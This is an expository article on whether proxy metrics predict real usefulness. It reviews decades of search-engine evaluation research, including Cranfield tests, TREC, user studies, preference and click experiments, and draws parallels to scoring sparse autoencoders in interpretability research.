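# Validating proxy metrics against downstream usefulness in interpretability research

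## What are proxy metrics, and why do search and interpretability research rely on them?

A proxy metric is an easily computed score that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. In information retrieval, the science behind search engines, researchers want people to find what they are looking for, and the usual proxy is a number computed from a ranked list of documents. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks such as language models. They want people to understand a model well enough to find or correct a fault in it, and their proxies are numbers computed from the model's internal activity.

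Search and interpretability research both aim for downstream usefulness, which is how much a method improves the result of a task that someone wants done, compared with doing the task without it. Validating a proxy metric means gathering evidence on whether methods with better scores are more useful. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's apparent effectiveness, which is how well it does on the test, from its actual effectiveness, which is how well it serves its purpose. An evaluation is valid to the degree that the two agree. According to the paper, search researchers have put much work into raising scores and relatively little into checking that agreement.

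### Why the real outcome is expensive to measure

To test directly whether one search engine serves people better than another, a researcher has to recruit people, give them search tasks and observe how they do. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008), in *The Good and the Bad System*, did this with 61 students, five of whom they excluded from the analysis. The other 56 each searched for eight topics, with seven minutes per topic. This single comparison between better and worse search results took about 52 hours of searching, plus a pilot study, training sessions and questionnaires.

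Searchers also differ from one another, so a small study may mostly reflect who happened to take part. In *Interactive Retrieval Evaluation*, NIST, the US standards institute that organises large search tests, described this variation as enormous. Clough and Sanderson, in *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections*, add that user studies are complex and often hard to replicate. Sakai (2013), in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, told students that researchers cannot ask users all the time, so they need metrics as surrogates.

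Interpretability researchers face a similar problem with auditors, the people or AI agents who examine a model for faults. To test whether a tool helps, experimenters need a model whose fault they know, auditors who do not know it, and comparable attempts with and without the tool. Auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour deliberately trained into a model, follow this plan. An auditor who has found the fault cannot be used again to look for it. Tool developers work much faster than these experiments allow. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained and scored more than 200 versions of one kind of tool, and they wanted the evaluations to finish within one to two hours per version.

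### The Cranfield design

The standard way to score a search system without users goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England. In the 1950s, librarians were arguing over rival schemes for indexing technical reports, and Cleverdon wanted data to settle the argument. His first large test, Cranfield 1, used 18,000 papers and 1,200 questions. Each question was based on one paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. The four indexing schemes succeeded about 74 to 82% of the time, as Cleverdon recalled in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* (1991). Critics objected that basing the questions on the documents made the test artificial.

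For Cranfield 2, in the 1960s, Cleverdon wanted a laboratory setting "freed as far as possible from the contamination of operational variables". The team asked about 200 authors of recent research papers to state the problems behind their papers as questions, and to rate the papers they had cited for relevance to each question on a five-point scale. The cited papers became a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions, about 390,000 pairs in all, and sent each question's author any document that looked relevant, for a final judgement.

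A test collection has three parts: a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (statements of what someone wants to know), and relevance judgements recording which documents answer which topics. Once the collection is built, researchers can reuse it to evaluate any search system without involving searchers. They run the system on the topics, look up each returned document in the judgements, compute a score for each topic, and average the scores.

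Cleverdon's team used the design to compare 29 index languages, far more than anyone could have tested on real library users. To their surprise, single words taken straight from the documents ranked third, behind two variants that merged word forms or synonyms, and most of the elaborate schemes built on multi-word concepts ranked near the bottom.

TREC, the shared evaluation campaign that NIST has run since 1992, applies the same design to much larger collections. Assessors judge only a pool of documents drawn from the top results of the participating systems, but judging is still the expensive part. Thomas and colleagues cite an account of six contractors working for two to four weeks on one TREC task, which typically yields only a few tens of judged queries. Even so, Voorhees says in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that test collections make experiments both cheaper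 and statistically more powerful than user studies.

The test simplifies how people search. Clough and Sanderson list its assumptions: each document's relevance is independent of the others, all documents are equally important, the searcher's need never changes, one set of judgements represents all users, and the list of relevant documents is complete. Most of these assumptions fail in real searches. For example, a second document that repeats the first is of little use to a reader but still earns full credit in the test. *TREC*, an overview of the campaign, defends the simplification on the grounds that a system must do this abstract task well to support real searches, even though doing it well is not sufficient.

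### Scoring a ranked list

*Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) gives the usual definitions of precision, the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the fraction of all relevant documents that the system retrieves. Neither measure accounts for the order of results, which matters a good deal to someone reading from the top.

Suppose a topic has two relevant documents, and a system ranks them first and third in a list of five. Precision over the five is 0.4, and it would still be 0.4 if the relevant documents came fourth and fifth.

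Average precision (AP) brings in the order. It takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, adds these values up, and divides by the number of relevant documents that exist, $R$:

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k} P(k)\,rel(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the precision over the top $k$ documents, and $rel(k)$ is 1 if the document at rank $k$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. At rank 1 the precision is 1/1 and at rank 3 it is 2/3, so AP is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. A relevant document that the system misses adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $R$, so omissions also lower AP. MAP is the mean of AP over all topics and was for many years one of the main scores in search research.

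Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) can also handle degrees of relevance. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, started from two observations: highly relevant documents are worth more than marginal ones, and a document far down the list is worth less because the user is less likely ever to look at it. So each document contributes its relevance value divided by a number that grows slowly with rank. In a common version for yes-or-no judgements,

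$$DCG = \sum_{i} \frac{rel(i)}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

and nDCG is this sum divided by the sum for a perfect ranking. In the example, the document at rank 1 contributes 1 and the one at rank 3 contributes 1/2, for a total of 1.5. A perfect ranking would have the two documents at ranks 1 and 2 and a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. So nDCG is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92.

The discount is a guess about how people read, and different guesses give different scores. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original formula, with the base-2 logarithm from their examples, does not discount rank 2 and gives the same list a score of 0.82.

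### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at each layer to predict the next word. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning because the model uses the same numbers to represent many concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that each correspond to something a person could name, such as text about cake or words beginning with S.

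A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such patterns. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $h$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of $h$ is one candidate feature. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original from the few active entries, giving $\hat{x}$. In the basic version that Karvonen and colleagues describe,

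$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalizes the total size of the entries in $h$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

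The most common scores come almost directly from this objective. Researchers report the reconstruction error or a related score called loss recovered. To calculate loss recovered, they put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next word. The score is 1 if the model predicts as well as before, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations set to zero. Suppose the model's prediction error is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the rebuilt activations and 10.0 with zeros. Then loss recovered is (3.2 − 10.0)/(3.0 − 10.0), or 0.97.

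Sparsity, written $L_0$, is the average number of features active at once, typically between 20 and 200. Allowing more active features makes reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison uses SAEs with similar sparsity.

Neither number depends on what any feature means. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features, only one active at a time, could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation pattern its own feature. Its scores would be ideal even though it explained nothing.

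The automated interpretability score tries to get at meaning. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, for instance "mentions of legal contracts". It then receives fresh passages, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which are which. The score is the fraction it gets right. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compute it as

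$$\text{score} = \frac{C}{M}$$

with $C$ the number of correct predictions and $M$ the number of test passages. Twelve correct predictions out of fourteen would give 0.86. (They call this the "average precision" of the predictions, but it has nothing to do with the AP of search.) Researchers score a sample of features in this way to characterise the whole SAE.

### Three questions to ask of any score

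Urbano (2011), in *Information Retrieval Meta-Evaluation*, applied validity checks from experimental science to search. Three similar questions come up throughout the comparison between search and interpretability.

**Is the score repeatable?** A score is of little use if a different judge or set of topics would reverse the result. Sanderson describes an early test by Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton, who collected two sets of relevance judgements for 48 queries, one from the people who wrote the queries and one from subject experts. The two groups often disagreed about individual documents, but three configurations of a search engine ranked in the same order under both sets of judgements. Three configurations are too few for a strong test, though Cleverdon got the same result with the Cranfield judgements. The equivalent check for an automated interpretability score would be to change the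 language model that writes and tests the descriptions.

A metric may not measure what its name suggests. Urbano's example is a study that rates the quality of a search engine's results by the number of visits to the site, which measures popularity instead. Interpretability scores are open to similar doubts. The automated score measures how well a language model predicts activations from a description, not whether a person would understand the feature. Sparsity is supposed to favour features that each stand for one clear concept, but Karvonen and colleagues describe a way it can do the opposite. A feature for words starting with S may be active on 95% of such words and inactive on an arbitrary 5% because a more specific feature has absorbed those cases, which makes the code sparser but harder to interpret.

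**Does it predict usefulness?** A score can pass the other two checks and still fail this one. Precision does measure the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, but Cleverdon thought that a rise from 30% to 40%, though significant in the laboratory, would hardly be noticeable to someone doing an actual search. He also doubted the value of high recall, because in forty years as a librarian he could remember only four occasions when a user wanted everything on a subject.

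A score can also mislead when its test tasks differ from real use. Links between pages are extremely helpful for ranking web search results, but Thomas and colleagues recall that several teams in TREC's early web search tests concluded that links didn't help, or even did harm. The test tasks and relevance criteria were unlike what people do on the web.

### How far the two fields correspond

| In search | In interpretability |
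|---|---|
| Search system | Tool, such as an SAE |
| Searcher | Auditor |
| Finding the information needed | Finding or correcting a fault in a model |
| Relevance judgement | Feature label (the written description) |
| Precision, AP, nDCG | Reconstruction error, sparsity, automated interpretability score |

The match is only partial, and it is weakest in the row on judgements and labels. Relevance judgements exist independently of the system under test, so researchers can score every system against the same ones. A feature label, however, describes something the tool itself produced. Another SAE will have different features that need their own labels, so two SAEs may receive the same automated interpretability score for quite different features.

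Search and interpretability also differ in who can judge the answers. Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "gold" for judgements by a person who knows the subject and actually needed the information. The people who wrote the Cranfield questions come close to meeting that standard. No one can judge a feature inside a language model with the same authority. Karvonen and colleagues say researchers fell back on reconstruction and sparsity because they lacked any such ground truth, and these two scores can be computed without judgements.

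## Did search systems with better test scores help people search?

Between 2000 and 2008, several research groups gave people search systems with known laboratory scores and measured how well the people did. Most of these experiments found little or no benefit from the higher-scoring system, but one of the largest found a clear benefit. Differences in how the experiments were designed account for much of the disagreement.

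### Two ranking formulas and six topics

In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) first ran laboratory tests of several ranking formulas on 14 topics from earlier TREC experiments, to find the one that most outperformed a standard baseline. The baseline, TF*IDF, scores a document by how often it contains the query words and gives rare words more weight. A variant of a newer formula, Okapi, did best, raising average precision from 0.21 to 0.39, an improvement of 81%.

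They then put both formulas behind the same interface and recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students. Each person searched for six new topics, three with each formula, and had 20 minutes per topic. The task was to find as many different examples of something as possible, such as countries that import Cuban sugar. They measured instance recall, the fraction of all known examples that appeared in the documents a person saved.

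Average instance recall was 0.33 with the baseline and 0.39 with Okapi. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic. Hersh and colleagues concluded that laboratory and user experiments do not give the same results, though they warned that they had tested only six topics and one kind of task.

Hersh and colleagues failed to detect a benefit to users, but their results don't show that there was none. When they repeated the laboratory test on the six new topics, Okapi's advantage shrank from 81% to 17.6%. (The new topics had about three times as many relevant documents, which may have made them easier for the baseline.) Users' instance recall rose by 18.2%, a relative gain about as large as the one in the laboratory. The two percentages measure different things and need not match, but they give no sign that the benefit disappeared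 when people used the system. The experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of this size from chance. A calculation from the p-value suggests that the true difference in instance recall could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.16.

The results for individual topics fit the laboratory scores less well. On a topic about declining birth rates, Okapi's average precision was 0.23 and the baseline's was 0.05, yet users did no better with Okapi. On two other topics, Okapi scored lower than the baseline, but users did no worse with it. However, only 12 people used each formula on each topic, so one or two unusually good or bad searchers could shift a topic's result. The Cuban sugar topic was especially sensitive to this because it had only 16 relevant documents.

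Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, then tested a different task, finding answers to factual questions. According to Al-Maskari and colleagues, 24 people used two systems with MAP scores of 0.27 and 0.35, and those with the better system did not answer significantly more questions. But Smith and Kantor (2008), in *User Adaptation*, report that those with the weaker system entered three times as many queries to reach the same success. The better system seems to have saved its users effort, which a count of correct answers does not measure.

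### How large must an improvement be?

A different approach is to build result lists of known quality and see how good they must be before people benefit. In *When Will Information Retrieval Be "Good Enough"?*, Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) took the output of a strong search system and corrected its errors one at a time, in random order, until each list reached a chosen score on bpref, the average share of non-relevant text that a piece of relevant text outranks.

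Allan and colleagues hired 33 people and later excluded six who had not fully understood the task. The 45 topics included which US states and territories hold caucuses instead of primaries. People worked through a list of passages and highlighted at least one for every distinct answer they found. They had no time limit and could not enter their own queries.

Better lists did help people search. As bpref rose from 50% to 98%, the average time per topic fell from about 58 minutes to 40, and the share of answers that people found rose from 0.38 to 0.56. Productivity, measured as the share of answers found divided by the time taken, rose steeply as bpref went from 50% to 60%, stayed roughly flat from 60% to 90%, and rose steeply again from 90% to 98%.

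If that pattern is right, a search system could score much better in laboratory tests without making its users any more productive. Allan and colleagues started from a system with an average bpref of 62%, and 72% on its easier topics, so for many topics it was already in the range where a higher score made little difference to users. They suggested working on the hard topics, where a rise from 50% to 60% would help users most.

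The flat stretch is less certain than the overall trend. The hard topics appeared at levels from 50% to 90% and the easy ones from 80% to 98%, so people at the two ends of the scale were working on different topics. Allan and colleagues saw the same trends within each group, but they had data from only eight topics at the lowest level and advised readers to take the significance tests "with a grain of salt".

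They also found that people stopped searching when they believed they had found every answer. Even with nearly perfect lists, they had found less than 60% of the answers on average, so better ranking can do little to help people who stop too early.

### When the score does not fit the task

Many searchers need only one good document. *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006) tested this case with artificial result lists whose MAP ranged from 0.55 to 0.95. Thirty people used the lists to search for documents on 50 topics. In one task, they had to find a single relevant document as quickly as possible, and MAP had no significant relationship with the time they took. In the other, they had five minutes to find as many relevant documents as they could, and a higher MAP helped only a little.

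One possible reason is that MAP rewards a system for finding all the relevant documents, while the first task needed only one. Suppose a topic has ten relevant documents. One system ranks a relevant document first and misses the other nine, so its average precision is 1/10, or 0.10. Another puts a useless document first and all ten relevant ones straight after it. Its average precision is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{3}+\cdots+\frac{10}{11}\right) = 0.80$$

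The second system scores eight times as high, but someone who wants one document and reads the results from the top will find it sooner with the first system.

The range of scores may also have mattered. The real systems in the 2000 and 2001 experiments had MAP scores of about 0.3, lower than even the worst of the artificial lists. Most of the artificial lists probably already had a relevant document near the top, so a higher score could do little to help people find just one faster.

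Turpin and Scholer re-analysed their data using precision at rank 1, which depends only on whether the first result is relevant. People seemed to do better when it was, but too few lists began with a non-relevant document to confirm this. *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation* (Scholer and Turpin, 2009) describes the experiment they ran to test it. Each list had ten results, with the same pattern of relevance from rank 2 down, but the first result was non-relevant, relevant or highly relevant. Students had to imagine that their boss urgently needed information on a topic, and to save one useful document as fast as they could. The analysis covered 37 students and 24 topics.

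This time the score did predict how people performed. In *The Psychophysics of Search* (Scholer, 2012), the median search took about 90 seconds when the first result was non-relevant and about 70 seconds when it was highly relevant (p < 0.0001). A first result that was relevant but not highly relevant was not clearly better than a non-relevant one (p = 0.099). The usual yes-or-no scores hide this difference because they give a marginal document the same credit as an excellent one. TREC assessors count a document as relevant if any part of it would belong in a report on the topic. Scholer and Turpin cite an analysis of 38 TREC topics in which about half the documents that counted as relevant under this rule were only marginally relevant.

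Users also differ from assessors in what they accept. In a separate task, Scholer and Turpin asked the students to judge documents that TREC assessors had already judged. About half were "generous", accepting more than 50% of the documents that the assessors had rejected. A relevant first result saved these students only about 3 seconds, which was not significant. It saved about 16 seconds for the strictest students, who usually rejected marginal documents. A system can therefore improve by the assessors' standard without helping people who would have been content with its earlier results.

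After an experiment has failed, researchers can easily blame a mismatch between the score and the task. In *Users' Effectiveness and Satisfaction for Image Retrieval*, a small study of image search, Al-Maskari, Clough and Sanderson (2006) objected that earlier researchers had set tasks about finding many answers, while MAP measured precision. Scholer and Turpin objected that MAP rewards finding many documents, while their users needed only one. MAP depends on both precision and how many relevant documents are found, so someone can call it a poor fit for almost any task. The experiment with the first result is better evidence because the researchers chose the score to suit the task beforehand. But they also stopped the students from entering a second query, which real searchers often do when the first results are poor.

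### Searchers who make up for a poor system

Smith and Kantor thought that people might succeed with poor search systems by changing how they search. They had 36 people look for good information sources on 12 topics, with a $40 prize for whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. Everyone believed they were using ordinary Google, and for the first four topics they were. For the next four, a control group of 12 kept using ordinary Google. A second group of 12 received only results from about rank 300 onwards, presented as the top results. The other 12 usually received the same poor results but occasionally got a better list.

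Smith and Kantor measured the effect of the poor results by comparing how each group changed between the first four topics and the next four, after adjusting for differences between people, topics and the order of searches. Neither group with poor results took significantly longer or found significantly fewer good sources than the control group. The group with consistently poor results entered about 0.27 more queries per minute relative to the control group, compared with an average of a little under one per minute in the whole experiment. The group that sometimes got better lists did not speed up.

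Both groups also picked out a larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens. They may have been reading the results more carefully. Or the control group may have had so many good sources that they took a few and stopped, which Turpin and Hersh called saturation.

Smith and Kantor say that people with the degraded systems were as successful as the others, but their estimates are also consistent with a substantial loss. The group with consistently poor results found about 0.6 fewer good sources per search, relative to the control group, and the average was only 1.7. With a standard error of 0.4, the true loss could be zero or more than one source per search. The share of bad sources among those they chose also rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group. So there is good evidence that people worked differently when the results were bad, but not that their extra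 effort fully made up for the bad results.

Searchers can compensate for poor results by trying more queries. *Explaining User Performance in Information Retrieval* (Järvelin, 2009) describes a simulation of people looking for one highly relevant document. A single long query, averaging about 17 words, found one in the top 50 results for 95% of topics. Simulated searchers who began with one word and added another after each failure succeeded for 87% of topics within five queries, looking only at the first page of results each time. They usually succeeded even though many of their individual queries scored badly.

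Järvelin proposed scoring the session instead of the list, with a formula that includes the searcher's effort:

$$\text{session value} = \alpha K + \beta Q + \delta S + \gamma N + \theta G$$

$K$ is the number of search words typed, $Q$ the number of queries, $S$ the number of results scanned, $N$ the number of further result pages opened and $G$ the number of relevant documents found. The constants put effort and benefit on a common scale. Traditional scores in effect set every constant except $\theta$ to zero, so they count the documents found and ignore the work of finding them. In the simulation, the long query needed about 17 words and 5 scanned results. Adding a word at a time needed about 4 words and 23 scanned results, counting a final long query if all five short ones failed. The better strategy depends on whether the person minds typing or scanning more.

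Users may compensate for a poor tool, which matters for any test of a tool, including tests with auditors. An auditor with a poor interpretability tool might still find a fault by running more experiments on the model, and counting the faults found would then understate how much a better tool helps.

### The experiment that found a clear benefit

For their large 2008 experiment with 56 students, Al-Maskari and colleagues chose systems topic by topic. They ran three search engines on 56 TREC topics and, for each topic, called the engine with the highest average precision the good system and the one with the lowest the bad system. The same engine could therefore be good for one topic and bad for another. The contrast was large, with an average precision of 0.20 for the good system and 0.05 for the bad one. The students did not know which system they were using.

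People saved 3.37 relevant documents per topic with the good system and 2.21 with the bad one. Both figures are geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme values. With the good system, people also found their first relevant document sooner, entered fewer queries, found the task easier and were more satisfied.

To see how far the benefit depended on the size of the gap, Al-Maskari and colleagues divided the topics into four groups of 14:

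| Average precision, bad system | Average precision, good system | Relevant documents saved, bad system | Relevant documents saved, good system | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 3.16 | 5.00 | < 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.19 | 2.18 | 4.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.07 | 0.12 | 1.87 | 2.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 1.98 | 0.11 |

Users saved more relevant documents with the good system in every group, and the difference was not significant only where the gap was smallest.

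These counts are partly circular, because a saved document counted only if TREC's assessors had also judged it relevant, and the same judgements had determined which system was good. When everything the students saved is counted, the averages are 5.31 and 3.96, a gain of 34% instead of 52%. However, the researchers chose the systems by running the official topic text as queries, while the students wrote their own. The difference between the systems may have been smaller with the students' queries than the test scores suggest, which would make the students' gain more impressive.

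Al-Maskari and colleagues chose systems separately for each topic, so their result shows only that people do better when the results for their topic are much better. They did not test whether people would benefit from switching to a search engine with a higher average score over many topics. Such an engine is usually better on some topics and worse on others.

### Which explanation fits best?

The best-supported explanation is that there were too few topics. Hersh and colleagues collected 144 searches on six topics (24 per topic), while Al-Maskari and colleagues collected 448 on 56 topics (eight per topic). When the effect of a better system varies so much between topics, adding topics helps more than adding people on the same few topics. If the variation Hersh and colleagues saw is typical, a rough calculation suggests they would have needed around 30 topics for a good chance of detecting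 the gain they observed.

The Sheffield data fit this explanation. Al-Maskari and colleagues also pooled the 28 topics with the smaller gaps, where average precision was 0.08 for the good system and 0.05 for the bad one. Users saved an average of 2.24 relevant documents with the good system and 1.79 with the bad one, and with this many topics the difference was significant (p = 0.02). The 0.03 gap in average precision was smaller in absolute terms than the gaps in the 2000 and 2001 experiments.

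The gap was larger in relative terms, though, and relative gaps give more support to the idea that some gains are too small to matter. When the researchers grouped topics by relative gap, the group with the smallest gap had average precisions of 0.11 and 0.14, a rise of about 30%. Users saved only 8% more relevant documents, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). Turpin and Hersh's systems had also differed by about 30%, and Hersh and colleagues' by less. The result suggests that any benefit from gains of this size is modest, but 14 topics are too few to show that there is none.

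The choice of score mattered too. In the Sheffield experiment, precision over the top 10 results best predicted how soon people found their first relevant document, while precision over the top 200 best predicted how many they saved (correlation 0.62, against 0.42 for average precision). Part of the 0.62 correlation may come from the topics, because a topic with many relevant documents tends to have more of them in the top 200 and more for users to find.

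Järvelin was more pessimistic. Citing the studies that had found little or no benefit, he argued that test scores are only weakly connected to how people perform, and that no amount of work on ranking methods or traditional scores would change this. The Sheffield findings, which he did not discuss, make that hard to accept as a general rule, since large improvements in search results clearly helped people who wanted many documents. His point about effort is stronger, because several of these experiments would not have detected the benefit of a system that let people do equally well with less work.

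The experiments leave the most uncertainty about improvements of 10 or 20%, because detecting a benefit that small takes far more searches than these groups could collect. That is one reason to study people's clicks and their preferences between result lists instead.

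## When do search metrics agree with users' preferences and clicks?

When people choose between two lists of search results, they usually pick the one with the higher test score, even when the lists are similar. Agreement depends on the metric, the number of queries in the test, and whether the reader is a person or a language model.

### Why choices reveal more than search times

An experiment that times searchers has to compare separate searches, which differ for many reasons besides the quality of the results. Some people read faster, some topics are harder, and people with poor results may enter more queries, as Smith and Kantor's participants did. When one person sees two lists of results for the same query and says which is better, the person and the topic are the same for both lists, and the person can't make up for the weaker list by working harder.

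Suppose a better list of search results saves people 5 seconds on average, but search times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds. By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need about 1,000 searches with each list for an 80% chance of detecting the saving. If 65% of people would choose the better list when shown both, about 85 choices would be enough.

Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) noted in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* that earlier studies of how well people searched mostly found effects only when the systems differed greatly. They also noted that a smaller group of studies let people choose between results and found clear preferences even when the difference in quality was subtle. But a choice shows only which list someone prefers, not how much better it is, and people may reliably prefer a list that would save them just a second.

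### Choosing between two lists

Sanderson and colleagues used results from 19 systems that ten research groups had entered in a TREC web search task. Across 30 topics, they found 79 pairs of result lists with the same number of relevant documents in the top ten. Each topic had several subtopics, which were different things someone typing the query might want.

They recruited 342 people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a query, a description of one subtopic and two lists of titles, links and short extracts. They could prefer either list, call them equally good or say that neither was relevant. Some questions were traps in which one list answered a different query, and the researchers rejected the 46 people who failed these, leaving 296. The study cost just under $60.

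Treating each subtopic as a separate search gave 250 comparisons. The table shows how often most workers preferred the list with the higher score, leaving out comparisons where the scores were tied. (These are the corrected figures, because the version first published had errors in several tables.)

| Metric | What it rewards | All comparisons | One list had no relevant results | Both lists had relevant results |
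|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG | Many relevant results, near the top | 65% | 72% | 58% |
| Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) | A first relevant result near the top | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| Expected reciprocal rank (ERR) | Relevant results near the top, with less credit for later ones | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| Precision at 10 | Many relevant results, in any order | 62% | 72% | 49% |

Workers agreed with nDCG in 65% of comparisons, disagreed in 27% and had no overall preference in the rest. The four metrics did not differ significantly over all the comparisons.

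Agreement was highest when one list had no relevant results. When both lists had relevant results, workers agreed with precision at 10 43 times and disagreed 37 times, hardly better than chance. Precision at 10 also gave the two lists the same score in 40 of these 128 comparisons, while nDCG did so in only three.

The workers' comments suggest why no metric did better. Of 1,307 comments that explained a definite preference, 265 mentioned a particular site the worker hoped to see, such as a Wikipedia article or the ESPN home page. Yes-or-no relevance judgements don't record such preferences. Some workers also objected to advertisements, dead links or repeated results.

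Sanderson and colleagues then combined the votes for each topic's subtopics to test metrics that reward a list for serving people with different needs. Agreement ranged from 60% to 69%. The simplest of these, the share of subtopics that the top ten results covered, had the highest agreement.

The workers were imagining an information need and judging mostly from short extracts. Sanderson and colleagues caution that the workers' preferences do not show whether they would have searched more successfully with the list they chose.

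### Letting clicks decide

Interleaving gets a similar choice from people doing their own searches. A search engine merges the results of two rankers, the programs that order its results, into one list and counts the clicks on each ranker's contributions. The team-draft version works like two captains picking players:

1. A coin toss decides which ranker goes first.
2. The search engine takes that ranker's highest result that is not yet in the merged list and adds it. It then does the same for the other ranker.
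3. It repeats the toss and the two picks until the list is full.
4. The user sees one ordinary list. Each clicked result counts for the ranker that supplied it, however often the user clicks on it.
5. The ranker with more clicked results wins that search. The experimenters ignore ties.

The coin toss gives both rankers the top position equally often. Otherwise, one of them would get extra clicks because people tend to click on whatever comes first.

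*Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) describes a query about the actor Shaun Cassidy for which one ranker put a Facebook page first and Wikipedia second, while the other put Wikipedia first. When the two rankings are merged, a coin toss decides which ranker picks first, but either way the Facebook page is credited to the first ranker and the Wikipedia page to the second. A click on Wikipedia therefore counts in favour of the second ranker. Such clicks gave it the win in 19 of the 27 searches that had a winner.

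Radlinski and Craswell compared interleaving with ordinary metrics on five pairs of rankers from the development of a large commercial search engine. Three pairs reflected major revisions, which changed nDCG and MAP by more than half a point out of 100. The changes in the other two pairs were less than 0.2 points. Trained judges had rated the top ten results for about 12,000 queries, and nearly every pair had about 220,000 user searches with clicks.

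To see how many queries a test needs, they drew random samples of different sizes and checked how often samples of each size favoured the ranker that the developers thought was better. With 50 to 200 queries, which is typical of TREC, nDCG favoured it in only 50 to 90% of samples. About 5,000 judged queries were as reliable as 50,000 searches with clicks, which gave the same winner at least about 95% of the time. For the two smallest changes, even 10,000 judged queries did not reach that reliability. A typical test collection is therefore too small to detect many of the improvements that search companies work on.

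Across the five pairs, the size of the difference in nDCG correlated at 0.88 with the size of the users' preference, compared with 0.69 for MAP and 0.66 for precision at 5. Five pairs are too few to show that nDCG is the best of the three, but they suggest that judges and users broadly agree about which changes are large.

The metrics and users' clicks disagreed about one of the small changes. The two rankers had almost the same nDCG, and MAP favoured the new one in about 85% of samples of 10,000 queries, but users' clicks significantly favoured the old one. If the clicks are right, the developers had made their search engine slightly worse and could not have learned this from the judged queries.

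Clicks also showed how often a ranking change affects users. The major revisions altered nDCG for about 80% of queries, but only about 40% of searches had a click below the top results that both rankers had placed identically. Many people want one particular site, click on it and leave, so changes further down make no difference to them.

### Metrics that model a reader

Researchers have also redesigned the metrics by observing how people search. *Users Versus Models* (Moffat, Thomas and Scholer, 2013) explains that every ranking metric implies a certain kind of reader. Precision at 10 implies a reader who looks at exactly ten results. Average precision implies a reader whose decision to continue depends on relevant documents further down the list, which a real reader has not seen yet.

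Rank-biased precision (RBP) starts from a more plausible reader, who looks at the first result and then, after each one, either continues or gives up:

$$RBP = (1-p)\sum_{i} r_i\,p^{\,i-1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance, from 0 to 1, of the result at rank $i$, and $p$, the reader's patience, is the probability that they go on to the next result. The reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ results on average, which is 2 if $p$ is 0.5 and 5 if $p$ is 0.8.

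How patient users are can change which system looks better. Suppose one list has a single relevant result at rank 1, and another has relevant results at ranks 2, 3 and 4. With $p = 0.5$, the first list scores 0.50 and the second 0.44. With $p = 0.8$, the scores are 0.20 and 0.39. The first list is therefore better for people who give up quickly but worse for people who keep reading.

To see whether people behave like this, Moffat and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 students and research staff during web searches. On average, the chance of continuing was about 0.75 at every rank, much as RBP assumes. But the chance of continuing after the first result varied between people, from 0.57 to 0.99. The odds of continuing also fell by two thirds by the time people had found as many useful pages as they had expected to need.

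Moffat and colleagues therefore proposed a metric whose reader wants $T$ useful documents and still needs $T_i$ of them after looking at $i$ results. The chance of continuing is

$$C_i = \left(\frac{i+T+T_i-1}{i+T+T_i}\right)^2$$

A reader who wants five useful documents continues past the third result with probability 0.85 if none of the first three was useful, and 0.81 if all three were.

A metric with a realistic model of the reader isn't necessarily better. ERR also has such a model, in which readers become less likely to continue after finding something relevant, but in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment it predicted users' preferences about as well as nDCG.

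### Usefulness instead of relevance

A metric also depends on the judgements used to compute it. Relevance labels show only whether a document is on topic, while usefulness labels show how much it helped a particular person with a particular task.

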